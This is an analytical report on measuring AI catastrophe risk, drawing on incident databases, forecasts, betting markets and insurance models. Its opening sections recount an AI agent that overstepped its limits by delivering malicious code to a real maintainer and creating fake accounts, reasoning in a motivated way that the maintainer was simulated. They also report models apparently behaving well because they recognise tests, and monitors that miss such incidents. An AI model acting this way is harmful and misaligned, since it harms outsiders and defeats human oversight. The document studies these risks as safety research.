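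Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, such as the project's use of AI coding tools. All of its clearly invalid reasons supported that conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task. A system waiting for a chance to take over would have little reason to risk exposure over a test puzzle. The attack looks more like the lesser crimes that Hubinger's critic expected from systems with small, short-term goals.

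### Scoring an attack that failed

If severity means the harm that occurred, the attack has a severity of zero and is excluded from the curve, because the formula for the tail index uses only events above a positive threshold. Even ten thousand failed attacks would leave the estimate unchanged. The AI Incident Database lists all 19 actions as a single incident, *Incident 1633*, with no identified harm. Counting the ten runs separately would not give ten independent events, because later agents found and reused accounts that one agent had left behind.

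Scoring the event by the harm it could plausibly have caused keeps it in the data, but the analyst has to decide which hypothetical outcomes to count. Järviniemi and colleagues list the project's low download count among the facts that Mythos 5 misread as signs of a simulation. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it might have reached very few people, but the same conduct towards a widely used project could have affected millions. Scoring the conduct therefore gives a much higher number than scoring this particular attack, and neither number accounts for how likely the harm was.

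Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which scores near misses at reactors by the estimated chance that each would have led to core damage. The Commission calls an event a precursor if that chance is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

Suppose a valve sticks open and two cooling systems remain. One fails to start 1 time in 100 and the other 1 time in 50. If these failures are independent, the chance of core damage is 1 in 5,000. But if both systems also depend on a power supply that fails 1 time in 1,000, the chance rises to about 1 in 830, and the event becomes a significant precursor. The valve fails in the same way in both cases, and nobody is hurt in either.

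The same method could put failed AI attacks on a severity curve by counting each one as a fraction of an event. For example, a reviewer might have had a 20% chance of approving an attack that, if approved, had a 10% chance of causing a loss of at least $1 million and a 0.1% chance of causing a loss of at least $1 billion. The attack would count as 0.02 of a million-dollar loss and 0.0002 of a billion-dollar loss. Five hundred such attacks would add ten losses of at least $1 million and a tenth of a loss of at least $1 billion.

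Between those two points, the curve has a tail index of about 0.67, which comes entirely from the guesses of 10% and 0.1%. If the second guess were 0.001%, the index would be 1.33. An analyst who believed in a gap could just as easily choose guesses that produce one, so scoring near misses this way can't help us choose between the single-tail and gap hypotheses unless the probabilities come from somewhere else. Nuclear engineers can measure failure rates by testing pumps and valves thousands of times, but nobody has comparable rates for the steps between a malicious piece of code and a catastrophe.

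AI agents, unlike valves, can also try again. If a reviewer has a 5% chance of approving each attempt, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success. An agent that learns from each refusal would do better. Treating the safeguards as independent, as in the simple reactor calculation, would therefore understate the danger from a persistent agent. A score calculated for one model could also be far too low for its successor.

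### Scales for loss of control

Another option is to grade incidents by how far people lost control. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, proposed three grades in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025): deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The grade depends on how severe the harm is and how long it persists. The UK attack would be a deviation at most. The unsanctioned actions took place over about three days, but AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

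In later work, AISI's researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and used a narrower scale to record how far each model went towards attacking an outsider. The scale ranged from investigating a possible target, to creating a fake identity, to trying to deliver malicious code.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it stopped short |
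|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last two models have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be difficult. A scale that records only the final stage would not show why a model stopped. Opus 4.8's score may be too low, since about three-quarters of its runs reached a limit on text length before they were due to end.

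Like the severity scores in incident databases, such scales can't produce a tail index, but they may still help to predict which models will cause trouble. In November 2026 researchers tried to predict contained failures from a behavioural score and found a correlation of 0.84 across 13 models. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. Models from the same company may not be independent, which would make the interval wider.

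None of the failures was a catastrophe, so the data cannot show whether the score predicts catastrophes, and a tighter interval wouldn't change that. A model that concealed its aims would fit the correlation, because it would have a good score and few contained failures.

### Why did later models attack less?

Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5 in AISI's simulations. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may be part of the reason, but AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. The later models did this much more often and were better at identifying the test's purpose when asked.

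Both explanations predict fewer attacks. The second also fits accounts of sudden catastrophe, which expect a system to conceal its intentions and behave well until it can win. But a model can notice a test without having such a plan. It might have learned in training to be cautious in situations that resemble tests, and have no goal for the time after the test.

The number of informative runs may be much smaller than the total. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs. If the runs were independent, that would put its true rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. But if a model with the same record had recognised the test in 90% of its runs, only 30 runs would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and no attempts in 30 runs is compatible with a rate of almost 10%. Even those 30 might not all be informative, because a model may recognise a test without writing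 so in its reasoning.

A model may also attack because it thinks its surroundings are simulated and nobody can get hurt, which would inflate the measured attack rate. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate might be lower in a real network. But Mythos 5 had called a real maintainer simulated, so Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

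An experiment could separate the explanations by changing only whether a model suspects it is being tested. Researchers could make the same scenario more or less realistic, or suppress the internal activity that represents the suspicion. When the suspicion disappears, the attack rate should stay low if training made the model safer, and rise if the model was only behaving well for the test. Comparing runs with and without suspicion gives weaker evidence, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also be the most likely to prompt an attack.

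Researchers could also test models with kinds of temptation that the developer never included in training. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game the published alignment tests. A model that had become generally safer should do well on unfamiliar tests too.

Records of real work avoid the problem of artificial tests, but someone has to find the misbehaviour in them. After four earlier incidents, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This result is more reassuring about frequent, obvious attacks than about attacks that the model's faulty reasoning makes look acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring system would probably have missed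 one of the earlier incidents because of such reasoning.

None of this evidence can fully rule out strategic waiting. Researchers can offer a model a stolen password or a chance to cheat, but not a convincing opportunity to take over the world. A system whose only goal was takeover would decline the smaller opportunities, even if it didn't know it was being tested. Such tests are more informative about systems with smaller goals.

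### Low risk because of limited ability

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave low risk as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

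The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto its publication, but redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

If models have been safe mainly because their abilities are limited, a record of little harm is weak evidence that the next generation will be safe. AISI's simulations provide a small-scale example, in which the share of runs with an attempted delivery rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that more capable models may attack more partly because practical barriers no longer stop them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they did, a steady record of minor misbehaviour could end abruptly, even if no model had been hiding anything.

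### Was it a warning shot?

The writer Gwern Branwen objects that a "warning shot" is a conclusion, not an observation. In the UK test, people observed an AI agent submitting malicious code and using fake accounts. To call this a warning shot, they must also infer that the same tendency could lead to a catastrophe in a stronger system, and that inference depends on what they already believe about AI.

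Reactions to the test differed. AISI wrote that it had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had switched off the filters and left internet access on. Both can be right about the facts. Removing safeguards makes an attack easier to carry out, but it doesn't explain why a model would continue after saying, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person.

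The wider series of incidents did change some people's plans. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both described slowing part of their training to improve safety, and that several researchers and industry leaders came to favour slower AI development. A count of warning shots would still depend on who was alarmed unless the rule for inclusion were fixed in advance. One such rule would include every unsanctioned attack on a real person, whether or not it succeeds.

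## Forecasts and insurance estimates of very large AI losses

Neither the incident databases nor the attacks by AI agents in 2026 include a very large loss, so estimates of such losses come from forecasters and insurers. A forecaster who estimates both the probability that AI will kill a tenth of humanity and the probability that it will kill everyone gives two points on a severity curve. The slope between them is an implied tail index, which we can compare with the indices for wars and epidemics.

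### A 239% chance of catastrophe

Vasco Grilo, who also fitted curves to war deaths, made this comparison in an online exchange with the writer Michael Dickens. Dickens had roughly estimated a 30% chance that AI causes extinction and a 20% chance of superintelligence within ten years. Grilo multiplied these to get a 6% chance of extinction within ten years. He assumed that AI disasters follow the same kind of curve as wars, with a tail index of 1.60. On that curve, an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity is about 40 times as likely as one that kills everyone, so the chance of the less severe event would have to be 239%.

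That is impossible as a probability, but as an expected number of events it means about 2.4 such catastrophes in ten years and about a 91% chance of at least one. Dickens did not believe this, so either the 6% or the curve had to be wrong.

The tail index of 1.60 is doubtful. The studies of war deaths described earlier found indices of 0.53 to 0.67, and with a 6% chance of extinction, any index above 1.22 would put the chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity above 100%. The 1.60 looks like a density exponent, which would correspond to a tail index of 0.60. If so, the chance of such a loss is 24%, which is high but possible.

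In the model Dickens considered most likely, superintelligent AI kills either everyone or no one. He thought power laws often describe mixtures of different kinds of events, such as mass deaths from all causes, but saw no reason for deaths from superintelligence to follow one. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills only about a tenth of humanity within ten years at roughly 1 in 1,000. This could happen if, for example, a country gave an AI control of its nuclear weapons.

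Adding that to the 6% gives a 6.1% chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity. The implied tail index is about 0.007, so the curve is almost flat between a tenth of humanity and all of it, as the gap hypothesis describes. Grilo's calculation shows that Dickens's forecast is incompatible with a curve like the one for wars, but not which of the two is wrong.

Grilo estimated a 0.004% chance that an AI malfunction causes extinction before 2100, by fitting a power law to predictions of small AI catastrophes on the forecasting site Metaculus. Dickens objected that even someone 99% confident in this model would get most of their risk estimate from other models. If the remaining 1% of confidence goes to Dickens's estimate of 6%, the combined risk is about 0.064%, or 16 times Grilo's figure.

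Dickens added that uncertainty about the index raises the estimate even within the model. With an index of 1, an event 1,000 times larger is 1,000 times rarer. But if the index is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, averaging the two probabilities makes the event only about 63 times rarer, because nearly all of the average comes from the heavier tail, the one with an index of 0.5.

Grilo replied that power laws probably overestimate the probability of extinction, since real curves tend to fall faster as the death toll approaches the whole population. This is a reasonable correction to a power law, but it doesn't address the objection about other models.

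The forecasts of smaller catastrophes are also hard to place on a single scale. Around early 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, and a 25% chance of at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. These probabilities correspond to about 1.6 and 0.29 expected events. The implied tail index is 0.75 if we measure severity in deaths, but 0.32 in dollars. If we extrapolate from 1,000 deaths to the whole of humanity, extinction is roughly 800 times less likely under the first index than under the second.

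### Tail indices implied by pairs of forecasts

If p₁ is a small probability of an event of size x₁ or more, and p₂ is the probability of one of size x₂ or more, the implied index is

α = ln(p₁/p₂) / ln(x₂/x₁).

Forecasters can estimate the ratio directly in a Metaculus question from Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series*. They give the probability that the human population will fall by at least 95%, given that an AI catastrophe has killed at least 10%. The larger loss is 9.5 times the smaller, so an answer of 50% implies an index of about 0.31. At an index of 1.60, the answer would be under 3%.

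| Date | Median answer | Implied tail index |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 68% | 0.17 |
| Early 2025 | 50% | 0.31 |
| August 2025 | 22% | 0.67 |

The August 2025 value appears on the page for a related question, Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018). It implies an index close to those for wars and epidemics, but forecasters had been far from that value ten months earlier, and they disagreed widely. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) shows a median of 45% at some point after October 2024, with a range from 13% to 86%. The ends of that range imply indices of 0.91 and 0.07. For a climate disaster, the August 2025 forecast was only 1%, which implies an index of about 2.

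According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts about several dangers from experts on those dangers and from superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. Both groups stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hadshar gives the medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

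| Danger and forecasters | Over 10% of humanity dies by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Implied tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, experts | 12% | 3% | 0.60 |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 0.75 |
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.73 |

Experts thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than superforecasters did, but both groups' forecasts implied a similar proportional drop in probability from catastrophe to extinction. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill at least a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. In their forecasts, about one in six AI catastrophes kills everyone, compared with one in 54 nuclear catastrophes.

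The implied index also depends on the date. For AI, the superforecasters' figures give an index of 2.0 by 2030, 1.4 by 2050 and 0.75 by 2100. They apparently expected AI catastrophes to become more likely over time, and also more likely to kill everyone if they occurred. If so, a curve fitted to early AI disasters would underestimate later ones, even if the early forecasts were right.

The experts' two figures can't show whether the curve has a gap. They fit a power law, but they also fit a 3% chance of a takeover that kills everyone plus a 9% chance of lesser disasters that never kill more than a fifth of humanity. A forecast of the chance that AI kills at least half of humanity would help to distinguish these two possibilities, since the power law gives 4.6% and the version with a gap gives 3%.

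Medians also don't show that some people's forecasts have no finite index. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) found that 7 of 163 participants put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero.

How researchers ask the question may matter even more. In a survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they answered in percentages. If the extinction estimate alone fell by that much, the implied index would rise by 6. A Forecasting Research Institute employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject.

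Nobody will know for decades whether the long-range forecasts were accurate, so the tournament rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. The fifth who did this best gave forecasts with thinner tails for AI, with implied tail indices of about 1.3 for superforecasters and 1.1 for experts. But these figures come from only 16 superforecasters and five experts. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters may have done well because they know one another's views, not because they are better at predicting catastrophe.

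Changes in AI since 2022 may also have made the tournament's figures too low by its participants' own reasoning. When a follow-up survey asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, superforecasters raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

### Betting on AI death tolls

On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, a user called Scrooge McDuck created a series of questions on how many people an AI disaster would kill before 2029. The user's post, *The curve of AI death*, argues that plagues, wars and financial disasters follow power laws, so we should expect AI deaths to follow one too. It says the AI curve might be "spikier" because events could happen faster, but that thought experiments about superintelligence are too weak to justify a curve that jumps from a few car deaths to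 eight billion.

This is a sensible starting point for accidents and misuse. It is less persuasive for takeover because it depends on takeover being the same kind of event as a plague or a war, and people who expect a gap deny that.

Around early 2025, the prices implied a 56% chance of at least 10,000 deaths and a 55% chance of at least 1,000. These probabilities are inconsistent, because every disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. A trader could have paid 99 to bet on the 1,000-death disaster and against the 10,000-death one, with a guaranteed return of at least 100. But the profit was about 1% over several years in play money, and each question had fewer than 15 traders, so the error could easily persist.

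The series also has unclear boundaries. An AI disaster counts if the system acts maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgement, but not if it follows an authorised person's orders. Someone asked whether a pandemic would count if it started from a pathogen that a laboratory had used AI to design. The series' creator had not decided, but listed considerations such as how far human blunders caused the outbreak and how much the AI contributed to the pathogen's infectiousness. Cases like this are the most likely to fill the middle of the curve.

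Another question, Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, gives probabilities across the whole range of severities. It covers the worst harm that AI causes within three days by 2027, and treats 1,000 deaths as equivalent to $1 billion. The prices imply a 35% chance of at least 100 deaths or $100 million in damage, and a 5% chance of at least 100,000 deaths or $100 billion. The implied tail index is about 0.3, a heavier tail than for wars or epidemics. However, there has been almost no trading, so the prices are little more than a few people's guesses, and the top three ranges all have the same 5% probability.

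Betting markets have a worse problem with questions about extinction. Traders who bet on extinction and are right can't collect their winnings, so the bet is worthless even to those who consider extinction likely. Betting against it earns only a small return after years of waiting. *The curve of AI death* therefore compares such prices to opinion polls.

Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to avoid this by creating a question about extinction by 2030 that closes earlier without a result. Traders can still profit if the price moves their way before then, but they are betting on other traders' opinions. Around early 2025, this question stood at 13%, while a more conventional one about the same event stood at 5%. Questions about extinction by 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all stood at 12% or 13%. Taken literally, the 13% price for 2030 and the prices for later dates meant that almost all the risk of extinction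 by 2150 fell before 2030.

Questions about smaller disasters reduce this problem but don't remove it. Manifold's question *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* stood at 5%. Yudkowsky commented that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone, so the question covers only cases in which Manifold still exists to pay out. Its price could therefore be low even if traders thought extinction likely.

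### How insurers model losses

Insurers need a severity curve for a practical reason, which is to set a price. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, describe the compound Poisson process, a simple model that separates how often losses happen from how large they are. The total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the random number of events and each Z is the size of one loss. In the basic model, events happen independently at a constant rate, and the sizes are independent draws from the same distribution. The expected total is then the expected number of events multiplied by the average size.

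The distribution of loss sizes is the difficult part. Suppose a customer has one loss a year on average, every loss is at least $1 million, and the sizes follow a power law. The table shows the insurer's expected annual payout, before expenses and profit.

| Most the insurer pays per loss | Tail index 1.5 | Tail index 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $2.7 million | $7.6 million |
| $1 billion | $2.9 million | $19.5 million |
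| $100 billion | $3.0 million | $68 million |
| No limit | $3.0 million | Infinite |

Raising the limit from $50 million to $1 billion costs an insurer 8% more with the thinner tail and 2.6 times as much with the heavier one. A low limit therefore lets insurers sell policies without knowing much about the far tail.

### Could losses from AI agents become heavy-tailed?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), written by a large group of insurers and researchers, reports that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use of advanced AI grew about 4.5-fold each year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years, although the group considers the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

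At the same time, Trout and colleagues think the largest losses are growing. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 families were bringing wrongful-death suits against AI companies, and a solar company was suing Google over false claims in Google's AI search feature. The solar company said those claims had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues warn that rare and very large losses could come to dominate the expected cost if nobody controls the most extreme risks.

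These examples are weak evidence that the tail has become heavier, because more incidents would produce a larger maximum loss even if the curve had not changed. Trout and colleagues did not fit a distribution to the losses, so their warning is a judgement about how the technology will develop.

If they are right, insurers could lose the benefit of diversification. Normally, an insurer with more customers has steadier losses per customer, because good and bad luck average out. But if losses are independent and follow a power law with an index α below 1, the typical loss per customer grows as customers are added, because a larger portfolio is more likely to include an enormous loss. The typical total grows in proportion to the number of losses raised to the power 1/α. At an index of 0.75, 100 times as many customers produce about 460 times the typical total, or 4.6 times as much per customer.

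Insuring many customers may not protect an insurer if their losses share a cause, even when each loss is modest. If 10,000 insured companies use the same AI model, and a failure of that model costs each of them $1 million once a century, the insurer must be able to pay $10 billion in a single year. If the companies had these losses independently at the same rate, the annual total would almost never exceed $150 million.

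Three companies provide the models for over 80% of business use, according to Trout and colleagues. A fault could also spread through cloud services, common software tools or agents that interact, and a court ruling could expand many customers' liability at once. The danger is smaller because each provider runs several kinds of model, many applications can switch to another provider, and developers often fix faults quickly. Trout and colleagues think the risk of simultaneous losses is currently low or manageable, partly because insurers refuse to cover much of it.

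### What the policies leave out

Most insurance for AI agents is still "silent", meaning that older policies may cover AI losses without mentioning AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure was silent as of March 2026. Insurers have begun to remove this coverage. Since January 2026, standard wording has let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers that sell AI coverage often exclude large outages at the companies that supply the models. Current policies written specifically for AI pay at most $50 million.

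Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Some insurers offered coverage for invented answers, declining model performance or deepfake fraud. The researchers concluded that the only new problem was the failure of a model that many customers share. They quoted Kevin Kalinich, a broker at Aon, who argued that insurers might absorb one customer's very large loss but could not readily price an AI provider's mistake that hit many customers at once.

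*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks and proposes a specialised insurer for the largest AI developers. The 2026 report forecasts that private insurers will offer limited coverage for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and virtually none above that. It places AI-enabled bioterrorism and loss of control above the $50 billion threshold, where governments would have to bear most of the cost.

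Insurers' records will therefore contain little about the losses that matter most for the single-tail and gap hypotheses. Insurers also pay only up to each policy's limit, however large the loss. The number of events may also be in dispute. After September 11, billions of dollars depended on whether the insurance contracts counted the attacks on the Twin Towers as one event or two. For AI, insurers would have to decide whether thousands of similar errors from one faulty dataset count as a single loss.

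### Claims data and judgement

Trout and colleagues propose a pricing formula that starts with the severity of a loss, its probability and the amount of AI use, then adjusts for the type of system, the industry and the chance of simultaneous losses. As far as they know, public incident databases rarely if ever give exact dollar costs. Until insurers have enough claims data, Trout and colleagues would estimate probabilities partly from performance tests, and the upper range of severity from attempts to make the system fail. Such attempts may show the worst that one system can do to one customer, but not the total cost of the same failure at 10,000 companies.

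The actual claims data used in the argument comes mainly from other kinds of insurance. During the rise in ransomware attacks in 2020, the gap in payouts as a share of premiums between the best-performing and worst-performing quarter of large American cyber insurers widened from 53 to 74 percentage points. This suggests that choosing and monitoring customers carefully may reduce losses, but the figures are not evidence about very large AI losses. The $50 billion boundary is a judgement, as is the warning that an AI disaster with $100 billion in direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars. The study by Leung and colleagues measures what insurers publicly say they cover, not what they have paid.

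Insurers can't use their usual method to estimate the risk of human extinction caused by AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents involving similar drivers, but there is no comparable group of past cases for extinction caused by AI.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that, without past cases to work from, one team invent detailed catastrophes and separate underwriters estimate their probability and cost. American terrorism insurers already do something similar. For 2024, the government asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the wind and the amount of explosive.

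The method would replace a single guess about AI catastrophe with many smaller ones that people could examine and dispute. It could also add events that nobody has seen to the middle of the severity curve. But the shape of that curve would depend on which catastrophes people thought of. When the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chances of various global catastrophes, it included a category for surprises. One forecaster said this category was among the most likely sources of catastrophe, even though the group had tried to list everything that could plausibly go wrong.
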